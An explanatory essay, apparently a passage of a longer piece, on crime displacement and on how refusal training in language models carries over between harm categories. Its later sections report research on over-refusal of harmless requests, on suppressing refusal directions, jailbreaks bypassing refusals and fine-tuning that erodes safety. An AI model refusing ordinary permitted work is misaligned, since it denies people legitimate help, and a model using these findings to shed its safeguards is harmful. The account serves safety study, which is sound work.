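A hypothetical burglar has a 50% chance of getting away with $400 of goods and puts the cost of trying at $120, so burglary is worth $80 to him (0.5 × 400 − 120). Shoplifting offers an 80% chance of $100 at a cost of $50, so it is worth $30. A lock that halves his chance of success makes the burglary worth −$20, and he drops it. He then goes home if he values a quiet evening at $40, but goes shoplifting if he values it at $20. Once the lock is good enough to deter him, a better one doesn't change what he does instead, because that depends on how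 his second-choice crime compares with committing no crime.

A common simplifying assumption for a whole population is that people who lose their first choice switch to the remaining options in proportion to how popular those already are. Suppose that 30% of potential offenders choose the target, 20% choose other crimes and 50% do nothing. If the target becomes impossible to attack, the share choosing other crimes rises to 20/(20 + 50) = 28.6% and the share doing nothing rises to 71.4%. Other crimes rise by 8.6 percentage points while crime against the target falls by 30, so the displacement rate is 8.6/30 = 0.29.

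Under this assumption the rate has a simple formula:

displacement rate = share choosing other crimes ÷ share not choosing the target

The fraction of prevented crime that shifts to other crimes doesn't depend on how effective the protection is. If the lock only halves crime against the target, from 30% to 15%, other crimes rise from 20% to 24.3%. That 4.3-point rise is again 0.29 of the 15-point fall.

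People who favoured the target usually differ from everyone else in other ways too, and the shortcut leaves this out. The table shows three invented populations of 100 people each. In each population, 30 people initially choose the target, 20 choose other crimes and 50 do nothing. The second and third populations are each made up of two groups with different tastes, and people switch proportionally only within their own group.

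| Population | First group: target / other / nothing | Second group: target / other / nothing | Other crimes after a full block | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 30 / 20 / 50 | none | 28.6 | 0.29 |
| Most who choose the target want money from any source | 25 / 14 / 1 | 5 / 6 / 49 | 43.9 | 0.80 |
| Most who choose the target want only that target | 29 / 1 / 10 | 1 / 19 / 40 | 23.0 | 0.10 |

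The displacement rate ranges from 0.10 to 0.80 across the three places, even though their crime figures from before the protection would look identical. Working out displacement therefore requires knowing who commits the crime and why, not just how common each crime is.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, people who steal to pay for an addiction, or who make a living from crime, are the most likely to look for a replacement that pays about as well. Casual offenders are more likely to stop. For example, someone who occasionally steals from the local supermarket won't start stealing across town just because the shop has hired a guard. After policing and street closures disrupted a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved to other areas. Many had done the work because it was an easy way to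 make money, and they stopped when it became harder.

Skill and local knowledge also limit switching. Offenders prefer places and methods they already know, and even a determined one needs time to learn new ones and commits less crime in the meantime. Other criminals may keep newcomers out. After police closed a street-corner marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, none of its dealers were in the market that people claimed it had become, which was much smaller and sold heroin.

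From 1980, a German helmet law made it risky to steal a motorcycle on impulse, because a thief riding without a helmet was easy to spot. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000. Bicycle thefts rose until 1983 but were lower in 1986 than in 1980. If the law caused the whole rise in car thefts, the displacement rate from motorcycles to cars was 6,000/100,000, or 0.06. Young men who stole motorcycles for fun apparently didn't find cars or bicycles a good replacement, and cars are harder to steal.

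### Five ways for crime to move

Criminologists distinguish five kinds of displacement. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, illustrates some of them with the case of a town that gates the alleys behind a row of houses to keep burglars from using the back doors. Burglars might come in through the front door instead (a change of tactic), break into shops (a change of target), or start robbing people in the street (a change of crime type). They might also move to a street without gates (a change of place) or come when the gates are open (a change of time).

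Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, collected 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder or less rewarding, for example with better locks, cameras or street closures. Many evaluations included several examinations for displacement, in different areas or for different crimes, so the counts below are of examinations, not projects.

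| What might change | Times examined | Displacement seen | Diffusion of benefits seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Crime type | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactic | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The second row covers the 300 examinations of everything other than place. Displacement appeared in 28% of them and diffusion in only 17%. This row is a better guide than the total to whether protecting against one crime raises another, and it is less encouraging. People usually cite the total in the bottom row, where displacement and diffusion are equally common, but that balance comes entirely from the first row.

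Almost half of the examinations concerned place, and movement between places is by far the best-measured kind of displacement. Police record where crimes happen, and nearby streets are an obvious place to look for displaced crime. Changes of crime type are harder to measure because researchers have to guess which crimes a frustrated burglar might turn to, and some of the candidates, such as shoplifting and internet fraud, seldom reach police records. The time of a crime is easy to record, but only 31 examinations concerned changes in timing, too few to conclude much.

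These percentages are also crude because they ignore the size of each change. Two reviewers judged whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. A rise of three burglaries and a rise of three hundred would each count once. If crime in neighbouring areas only varied at random, a count like this would also find a rise about as often as a fall.

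How much crime is displaced matters more than how often displacement occurs, and the evidence on this is more encouraging for crime prevention. Guerette and Bowers could compare the amounts displaced and prevented in only 13 evaluations. Where crime had moved to nearby places, the amount displaced was usually smaller than the amount the project prevented. Older reviews were also encouraging. In 1993 John Eck found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies. A year later René Hesseling reported no displacement at all in 40% of 55 studies, but could not rule it out in the rest.

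Programmes that improve a neighbourhood in many ways at once seem to do even better. Researchers studying Britain's New Deal for Communities, a regeneration programme, looked at 383 zones around the places it served. Crimes other than the ones under study fell in 21 to 25% of zones and rose in at most 5%. Such a programme leaves an offender fewer unprotected alternatives than a new lock does, though it may also have made people less inclined to offend.

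### Measuring a shift between neighbouring areas

The weighted displacement quotient, whose formula is in the first section, measures the size of the shift. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing* (Cahill, 2011) describes it as a displacement measure divided by a success measure. The displacement measure is the change in the neighbouring area's crime as a share of crime in a control area, and the success measure is the same calculation for the target area.

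Suppose crime falls from 100 to 60 in the target area and rises from 100 to 110 in the neighboring area, while the control area stays at 200.

displacement measure = 110/200 − 100/200 = 0.05

success measure = 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.20

WDQ = 0.05 ÷ (−0.20) = −0.25

As before, the negative sign means displacement, which here cancelled a quarter of the gain.

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by the control area's later crime count turns the top into the neighbour's actual crime minus the crime it would have had if it had followed the control area's trend. The bottom becomes the same difference for the target. The quotient is therefore the displacement rate with its sign reversed, assuming that crime in all three areas would have changed by the same percentage without the project.

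That assumption can determine the result, as it did for the invented filter in the first section. If crimes in the control area had risen from 200 to 240, the expected number would have been 120 in both the target and its neighbour. The quotient would then be −10/−60 = +0.17, which counts as a diffusion of benefits.

The quotient is also misleading when the project has had little effect. If the target goes from 100 to 98 and the neighbour from 100 to 103, with the control steady, the result is −1.5, which looks like severe displacement. But counts of around 100 commonly vary by ten or so between periods by chance, so the result is meaningless. If crime instead rises to 120 in the target and 110 next door, the quotient is +0.5, which a careless reader would mistake for a diffusion of benefits. Analysts should check the success measure first and use the quotient only if that measure shows a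 clear fall.

Cahill used the quotient to follow crime around five public housing sites while contractors demolished and rebuilt them. She drew one ring around each site out to 1,000 feet and another from there to 2,000 feet. The two sites in Washington, D.C., consistently showed a diffusion of benefits. Results in Milwaukee varied, with displacement in some comparisons. She recommends the quotient because local officials can calculate it without statistical training, but warns that it only describes what happened. It has no margin of error, so officials can't use it to distinguish a real shift from chance.

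### Police patrols and the Bogotá experiment

Later reviews pooled studies that had counted crime in all three kinds of area. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found 44 studies of policing aimed at particular places, 16 of which had enough data to combine. Some of these reported several results, so the researchers ran the analysis once with the most favourable results and once with the least favourable. Crime in the surrounding areas fell relative to the control areas in both analyses. The ratio was 1.14 in the best case and 1.04 in the worst, where 1 means no change and anything higher means a fall. The range around the worst-case figure was 0.95 to 1.13, so a small rise was also possible. Another review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered 43 studies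 of larger areas and also concluded that displacement was uncommon.

Most of the studies in these reviews were small, and few assigned police to places at random. Because the area around a target is usually much bigger than the target itself, a small percentage rise there can add up to a lot of crime.

An experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, was large enough to look for a rise in crime near protected streets. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) worked with the city government on 1,919 stretches of street with moderate or high crime. They randomly assigned each one more police time, better municipal services such as lighting and rubbish clearance, both, or neither. For eight months, patrols on 756 of the streets rose from about 92 minutes a day to 169. The researchers also tracked crime on nearly 78,000 other streets within 250 metres.

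An earlier version of *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* estimates that the streets with extra attention had about 100 fewer reported crimes, and the city as a whole about 800 more. Both figures could be due to chance, and the fall is too small to divide by, so the implied displacement rate of 9 (a rise of 900 elsewhere for a fall of 100) should not be taken literally. The experiment does show that the programme failed to reduce crime much overall. The summary of the final version (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) rules out a total reduction of more than 2%.

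Nine hundred extra crimes over 78,000 streets is about one for every 85 streets. A typical study, which covers roughly thirty hot spots and the blocks around them, could not have detected an effect that small. The failure of earlier studies to find displacement is therefore weaker evidence against it than one might assume from the number of studies. Even so, of the nine better earlier studies of hot-spot policing that Blattman and colleagues count, six point to a diffusion of benefits and three to displacement.

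The estimated citywide effect of the patrols was 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent crimes. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them is. The researchers suggest that a thief who sees a patrol still wants money and goes to another street, while someone who is kept from starting a fight may have no reason to start one later.

I would be wrong to lean on the violent half of that result too heavily.

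The 2019 abstract reports a 5% fall in homicides and rapes, but the paper's introduction reports 1%, and the summary of the final version mentions only the displacement of property crime. The explanation does fit other evidence that Blattman and colleagues cite. In Mexico, drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and in India, drunk drivers took other routes to avoid police checkpoints.

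### Three cases of strong substitution

In 1970, steering-column locks became compulsory on new cars sold in Britain. New cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed about the same. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concludes that thieves switched to older cars without locks, and calls this one of the few documented cases in which displacement offset most of the gain.

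For every 100 original thefts, thefts of new cars fell by about 16 and thefts of older cars rose by about 16, so the displacement rate was close to 1 if car theft would otherwise have stayed level. If car theft would otherwise have grown by 20% over those four years, the 95 thefts of older cars per original 100 would have happened anyway, and the rate would be zero. The natural explanation is that thieves switched to older cars, but the shares alone can't prove it.

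The second case is terrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used a statistical model to predict each type of attack from the recent history of all the types, then tested whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers held hostages in a building increased. Stronger embassy defences similarly reduced sieges but increased assassinations in the long run.

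In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains that terrorist groups, like businesses, have limited resources, so they switch to similar attacks when one kind starts to require more resources. The replacement can be worse than the original. In an article by NSF, the US science funding agency, Sandler concludes that the shift from attacking facilities to attacking people may have led to fewer incidents but more deaths.

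The evidence that metal detectors reduced hijackings is stronger than the evidence that they increased other attacks. *Testing a rational choice model*, a study of hijackers with different motives, also found fewer new attempts once airports had metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints. But kidnappings and assassinations had many other causes in the 1970s, and the model has no comparison group of terrorists who never faced a metal detector. Many hijackers also had no political aim. Someone who hijacked a plane for ransom or to get to Cuba had little reason to turn to assassination, so any substitution probably came from organised groups.

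The third case, OxyContin, has the strongest evidence. This painkiller releases the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours. Crushing the original pill released the whole dose at once, and people who misused the drug snorted or injected the powder. In 2010, the drug's maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pill with one that was hard to crush or dissolve. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next four years, while heroin deaths in the United States more than tripled.

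Many opioid policies changed around 2010, when a version of OxyContin that was harder to misuse replaced the old pill, so a national before-and-after comparison can't show whether the new pill caused the rise in heroin deaths. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, therefore compared states, because the new pill should have had the largest effect where people had misused the old one most. Before 2010, heroin deaths were at the same level and followed the same trend in states with high and low OxyContin misuse. Afterwards they rose much faster in the high-misuse states. Each percentage point by which the new pill reduced OxyContin misuse came with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people.

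Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Heroin use was already rising slightly before 2010, as critics had pointed out, but that doesn't explain why the trend broke suddenly or why the break appeared mainly in the states with the most OxyContin misuse. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, which counts against the idea that some broader opioid policy was responsible.

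The study found no net effect on overdose deaths, so the displacement rate measured in deaths was around 1. This estimate is less precise than the heroin result because deaths from prescription opioids had already been rising faster in the high-misuse states, and the estimates of how they changed afterwards are noisy.

The rate could be quite different when measured in people. In an earlier survey of 153 OxyContin users, 33% had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those (about 23% of the whole sample) had switched to heroin. Only 3% had given up drugs. Many of the rest presumably kept taking OxyContin, since the new pill did not stop anyone from swallowing too many. Because heroin is more lethal, a fairly small number of people switching to it could cancel out the lives saved among people who stopped misusing OxyContin.

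### Close substitutes and lasting motives

In all three cases, people could get much the same thing another way. An older car served a thief as well as a new one, heroin acts on the body much as oxycodone does, and a kidnapping, like a hijacking, gives a terrorist group hostages and publicity. People's motives also remained after the protection was introduced. Addiction doesn't end when a pill becomes hard to crush, and a terrorist group doesn't give up its political cause when airports install metal detectors.

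Displacement should be small when offenders lack either a close substitute or a lasting motive. German motorcycle thieves lacked a close substitute, and people who get into fights may lack a lasting motive. How close a substitute is depends on what the offender wants, which official crime categories can hide. Heroin is illegal and OxyContin is legal by prescription, but they are close substitutes for someone with an opioid addiction. Car theft seems to have been a poor substitute for motorcycle theft, even though both are vehicle theft. Categories of AI misuse can have the same problem, because developers define them by type of harm and not by what users want.

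Offenders have less room to switch when protection also covers the obvious alternatives. When British post offices put up barriers against robbers who reached over the counter, some robbers began using sledgehammers. The barriers mostly withstood those too, and few of these robbers succeeded.

Displacement can also shrink or grow over time as substitutes become scarcer or easier to find. Steering locks eventually seemed to reduce thefts by people who only wanted a car briefly, presumably because older cars without locks were scrapped. With OxyContin, displacement grew. Alpert suggested in an American Economic Association article that reformulating the pill might still help in the long run, if fewer people started misusing opioids. But Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that over a longer period the change had stimulated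 illegal drug markets to grow and evolve. Users who switched to heroin gave dealers more customers, and a larger market is easier for the next user to find.

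## How far refusal training carries over between harm categories

Refusal training on one subject can change how a model handles others, because the model uses the same weights to answer requests about pathogens, fraud and hacking. If it learns to refuse harm in general, training it on biological weapons should also make it refuse more requests for help with fraud, which would be a diffusion of benefits. If it learns only a list of forbidden subjects, training it on biological weapons will not make it refuse more fraud requests.

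Models seem to learn an internal signal for harm that many categories share, along with signals specific to some categories. Refusal training on one category often carries over to others, but seldom completely, and it tends to carry over to harmless requests too.

### Finding a direction inside a model

Part of the evidence comes from looking at a model's internal activity. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers (3,584 of them in Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google). Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find where the model represents harm, they give it many harmful and many harmless prompts and subtract one average from the other:

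direction = average activity on harmful prompts − average activity on harmless prompts

Suppose the list had only two numbers, averaging (5, 3) on harmful prompts and (1, 3) on harmless ones. The direction would be the difference, (4, 0), because only the first number's average changes between the two kinds of prompt.

The choice of harmless prompts affects what the direction captures. If all the harmful prompts were about bombs and all the harmless ones about cakes, the direction would partly capture the difference between bombs and cakes. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, therefore used closely matched pairs. One pair consists of a request for a plan for a hidden indoor cannabis farm and a request for the same plan with heirloom tomatoes.

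Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers can also strengthen or suppress a direction while the model runs and see whether its answers change.

### From one refusal direction to several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the models' activations controlled refusal in the chat models they studied. Suppressing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and amplifying it made them refuse harmless ones. If the same direction controls refusal in every harm category, training that strengthens it for one category should also protect against misuse in the others.

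But that work treated many kinds of harmful request as a single class, as Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. Averaging over all the requests gives one direction even if each kind has its own. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6 (a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees), and several pairs were close to right angles.

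Yet strengthening any of the eleven had almost the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The main difference was in how it refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

Only six of the eleven kinds of refusal concern safety or content policy. The others include requests that are too vague to answer, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The safety directions were more like each other than like the rest. When Joad and colleagues suppressed a direction taken from general safety refusals, the model also largely stopped refusing requests for hate speech and help with crime, but it still refused 30 to 50% of the vague or impossible requests. Across different kinds of harm, the results are therefore closer to the original finding of a single refusal direction than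 the paper's title suggests.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a similar split between refusing harmful requests and refusing to reveal the model's own instructions. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. Strengthening features tied to the harm direction made Gemma-2-9B decline to explain how to learn Spanish, which its reply described as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Many of their tests used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, so the size of the split is less certain than its existence.

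These experiments show what happens when researchers push a model towards refusal. They give less evidence about how a model gets from a harmful request to a refusal without that push, which probably takes at least two steps. Park and colleagues build on a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Researchers can read the harm signal at the end of the user's request and the refusal signal just before the answer starts.

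In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal representation of harm drives its refusals. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many separate features, a few of which are active at a time. Suppressing harm features lowered the probability that an answer opened with "I", as in "I cannot help", by 0.71 in a small Gemma model and 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing random features lowered it by 0.06 and 0.04.

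Yeo and colleagues also compared features across seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. These shared features influenced refusal more than the category-specific ones did, even in the categories those specific features belonged to. To explain this, the researchers propose that specific features detect subjects such as drugs or violence and feed into a common refusal mechanism.

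A model can represent a request as harmful, such as one for help with fraud, and still answer it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied aligned models that were given further training on harmless data, as a company might do for a customer. In 84 of the 138 resulting models, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

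The harm signal that triggers refusal also covers less than a model's understanding of right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of a model's internal activity between 42 matched pairs of requests. In OLMo-3, an open model, about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the part that represented moral content, so OLMo might not refuse to help with a subtle fraud even if it could judge the fraud to be wrong. The result depends on the model, since Llama's refusals seemed to draw on moral content more broadly.

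### What remains after removing general harm

Categories could share a harm signal and still have signals of their own. Park and colleagues looked for these by taking the directions for 11 categories and removing the part that each had in common with general harm:

leftover = category direction − its part along the general harm direction

If the general harm direction is (1, 0) and an invented fraud direction is (4, 3), removing the general harm component from the fraud direction leaves (0, 3). Researchers added each such remainder to the activity of three models as the models read harmless instructions, then asked whether the instructions could cause harm.

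The leftovers for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made the models comply much more often. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five, which include fraud, economic harm and malware, had little or none. The order of the categories by effect was almost the same in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

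This suggests that models recognise fraud and malware as harmful mostly through the shared signal. If so, when training on another category strengthens that signal, models' refusals should improve more for fraud and malware than for hate speech. This prediction is based on internal activity, as the experiment involved no refusal training.

The leftovers could also cause refusals, but the pattern was less consistent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate leftover raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time, while the illegal-activity leftover raised them by only 5.1 points but caused refusals 7.1% of the time. Most leftovers also strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, even though they contained none of it where the researchers added them. The category signals and the general signal are therefore not independent, and changing one could well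 change the other.

### Training on one category and testing others

Only a behavioural test can show how much protection carries over. Ideally, researchers would train a model to refuse one kind of misuse, using no examples that also involve a second kind, and then measure how often it refuses the second. Few published experiments do this. The closest ones train small open models to refuse harassment, illegal acts or political manipulation, not biological weapons.

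In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral-7B trained to be helpful but not trained for safety. The model gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then trained it on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe answers to harmful requests.

The researchers trained the "broad" models on harmful requests from many categories, and the "narrow" models on requests involving only harassment or only illegal acts. They left out harassment requests that also involved weapons, and illegal-acts requests that also involved misinformation, so that they could use weapons and misinformation as unseen test categories. They wrote the safe answers according to four sets of ethical principles and trained eight narrow models, one for each pairing of a set of principles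 with a harm category.

All eight models were much safer than the original, both on harmful requests in general and on the category left out of their training. The least safe of the eight, which was trained on harassment, gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original, but it must still have answered at least a third of the harmful requests. The narrow models were also less safe than the broad ones. Training on harassment therefore gave substantial protection against requests about weapons, but it didn't replace training on weapons.

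Del Pinal and colleagues attribute this carryover to the characters that a model learns to imitate from its original training text. A few hundred examples of declining to help with harassment may lead the model to imitate a conscientious character, who would also decline to help with weapons. In support, they found that models trained on narrow examples written from a consequentialist viewpoint also agreed more with general utilitarian statements, so the models had learned more than to refuse. The experiment doesn't rule out that signals of harm shared between categories also contribute, which would be a simpler explanation and is compatible with theirs.

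The effect measured on benchmarks can be even larger. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda and targeted persuasion. Its refusal rate on those requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. On three broad benchmarks of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%.

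Most of this apparently near-perfect carry-over could have come from a general tendency to refuse. The model's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words or topics, rose from 2% to 74%. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on any test made up only of harmful requests, so such a test can't distinguish a model that has learned to recognise harm from one that has stopped being useful.

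The same caution applies to Del Pinal and colleagues' safety scores, which come from HarmBench and therefore from harmful requests only.

Other experiments test defences besides refusal training. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to stop customers' data from eroding a model's safety. The system compares a model trained on harmful examples with one trained on useful examples, and uses the difference to find and discard harmful fragments of the customer's data. In one test, the researchers left privacy violations out of the harmful examples but put them in the customer's data.

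After training on the filtered data, Llama-3-8B answered 53.03% of harmful requests on one general benchmark, compared with 87.57% without the filter. On another, the figures were 77.18% and 94.68%. The filter helped even though it had learned nothing about privacy, but the model still answered over half the requests on each benchmark. The benchmarks cover many kinds of harm, and the researchers did not report privacy separately, so the filter might have caught the violent and criminal material and missed much of the privacy material.

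In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), researchers built directions for seven harm categories and used them to steer Qwen3-8B towards safe answers. On 1,400 prompts from seven other categories, steering raised the share of safe outcomes from 94.07% to 95.57%, with no change for controversial topics and politics. The model had little room to improve, but failures still fell by about a quarter, from 83 to 62.

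Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer, rather than how it refuses. They found that disabling 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights (roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) greatly reduced harmful answers, even when jailbreaks had bypassed its refusals.

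They then picked the weights using examples from one category and measured the effect on another, dropping any example that belonged to both. When they tested malware weights on privacy, for example, they excluded requests for malware that steals personal data. Weights picked from malware examples also mattered for hate speech, physical harm and adult content. The effect carried over between almost all pairs of the five categories, and the weights barely overlapped with those the model needs for trivia questions.

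This is strong evidence that different kinds of harmful answer share mechanisms within the model. Safety training also seems to be partly responsible for these mechanisms. Safety-trained models showed a clearer separation between harmful answering and ordinary ability than other models did, and in OLMo-3 the separation grew over successive stages of training. The edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, so the edit left their knowledge in place. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

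Refusal training can also weaken a model's defences against harms that the training doesn't target. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that researchers trained on refusals for five areas of risk, aiming to give distressed users better help. The model refused nearly all harmful requests on one standard test and refused fewer harmless ones than before. But it did much worse than the original model on adversarial prompts outside the five areas. The researchers recommend it only for specialised uses, such as mental health services.

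*aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of many models, also concludes that safety generalises poorly. On its safety tests, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 16.8 percentage points. A gap of that size could exist even if refusal training carries over a lot, because some categories may be harder to recognise or developers may have trained more on the others. Comparing finished models can't show how wide the gap would have been without that training. The study also found a larger gap of 47 points, but it was between styles of jailbreak rather than categories of harm.

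### Why harmful training may spread further than safe training

When a model is trained to be harmful in one category, the harmfulness spreads widely to others. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found that two models trained towards harm in single categories averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for harmfulness across 16 categories, with privacy-trained models the main exception. Research on emergent misalignment has shown that training on bad behaviour in one narrow area, even one unrelated to dangerous requests, can make a model misbehave broadly. Orgad and colleagues found that this spread, too, depends partly on weights shared between areas.

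It is tempting to conclude that safe training must spread just as far. But if refusal takes two steps, breaking it is easier than building it. The model has to recognise the harm in a request, and that recognition has to lead to a refusal. In a simple version,

chance of refusal = chance of recognising the harm × chance that recognition leads to refusal

A model can be better at recognising some categories of harm than others, but the mechanism that turns recognition into refusal is largely shared across categories. Training a model to comply with harmful requests in one category can therefore break refusal in all of them. Safety training in one category may repair the shared mechanism, but it won't necessarily help the model recognise other harms.

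The table uses invented numbers to show how much difference this makes. "Link" is the chance that recognition leads to refusal.

| Model | Recognises weapons requests | Recognises fraud requests | Link | Refuses weapons requests | Refuses fraud requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 63% | 63% |
| The same, then safe training on weapons | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 100% | 70% |
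| The same, then harmful training on weapons | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7% | 7% |
| No safety training | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| No safety training, then safe training on weapons | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 100% | 70% |

Harmful training on weapons cuts fraud refusals by 56 points, while safe training on weapons raises them by only 7. The same safe training raises them by 66.5 points if the model starts with no safety training. This could explain why Del Pinal and colleagues saw large gains in a model that rarely refused anything, while the steering experiment produced small gains in Qwen3-8B, which was already safe on most prompts. A developer adding a biological defence to a commercial model also starts with a model that is already safe on most prompts, so the large gains in models without safety training are a poor guide to what that developer would see.

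The model is too simple in at least one way. Refusal training on weapons might also improve recognition of fraud through the shared harm signal, which would make the carry-over larger than 7 points. But even perfect carry-over could add only 37 points to a refusal rate of 63%, whereas harmful training could remove all 63.

A model fresh from pretraining mostly doesn't refuse requests, so later training has to teach it to. Reblitz-Richardson found that before this later training, OLMo already represented moral content but had only a weak forerunner of its eventual refusal direction (a cosine of 0.155). Harmful training may therefore undo a recent and fairly thin addition. The 84 models whose refusals weakened after harmless training fit this explanation, because nobody had tried to make them less safe.

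### Over-refusal as the cost of carry-over

The process that spreads refusal from one harmful request to another can also spread it to harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains this through the similarity between prompts as the model represents them. When a training step makes the model more likely to refuse one prompt, it also affects other prompts, roughly according to this rule:

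rise in refusal of prompt B ≈ rise in refusal of prompt A × similarity of B to A

Suppose the training prompt has a similarity of 0.8 to another harmful request and 0.6 to a harmless question that uses the same words. Raising refusal of the training prompt by 50 points would then raise refusal of the harmful request by 40 points and of the harmless question by 30. The rule is only approximate because similarities change during training.

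In the same paper's experiments, safety training raised the defence success rate of two mid-sized models above 90%, but they also came to refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. A smaller model's refusal rate for normal prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

Individual words can cause some of this spillover. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the examples "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are suspicious in a request about an attack but routine in a question about databases. If such words appear in training only in requests that the model is taught to refuse, it may learn to refuse harmless requests that contain them.

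Under the similarity rule, refusal training on biology could block legitimate science before it gives much protection against fraud, because a harmless virology question is probably closer to a biological weapons request than a request for a phishing email is. The over-refusal of ordinary virology questions described in the first section shows that such training can block legitimate science. But the politics-trained Qwen model gave far fewer unsafe answers even on subjects remote from politics, so topic similarity can't be the only factor.

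Developers can reduce over-refusal by also training models on harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, harmless examples containing words that trigger refusals worked much better than a general collection of harmless instructions. López-Ávila and colleagues paired harmful political requests with similar harmless ones. On new pairs, refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

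Teaching a model a sharp boundary between harmful and harmless requests is worthwhile within the trained subject, but it might undo some of the carry-over to others. A sharp boundary around political manipulation teaches the model which political requests to refuse, but nothing about weapons. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from another source with the model's own answers to harmless prompts, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe answers on the broad benchmarks rose modestly. For another set of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, they report in one place that unsafe answers also fell and in another that they rose from near zero. It is therefore unclear how much this training weakens refusal in other categories.

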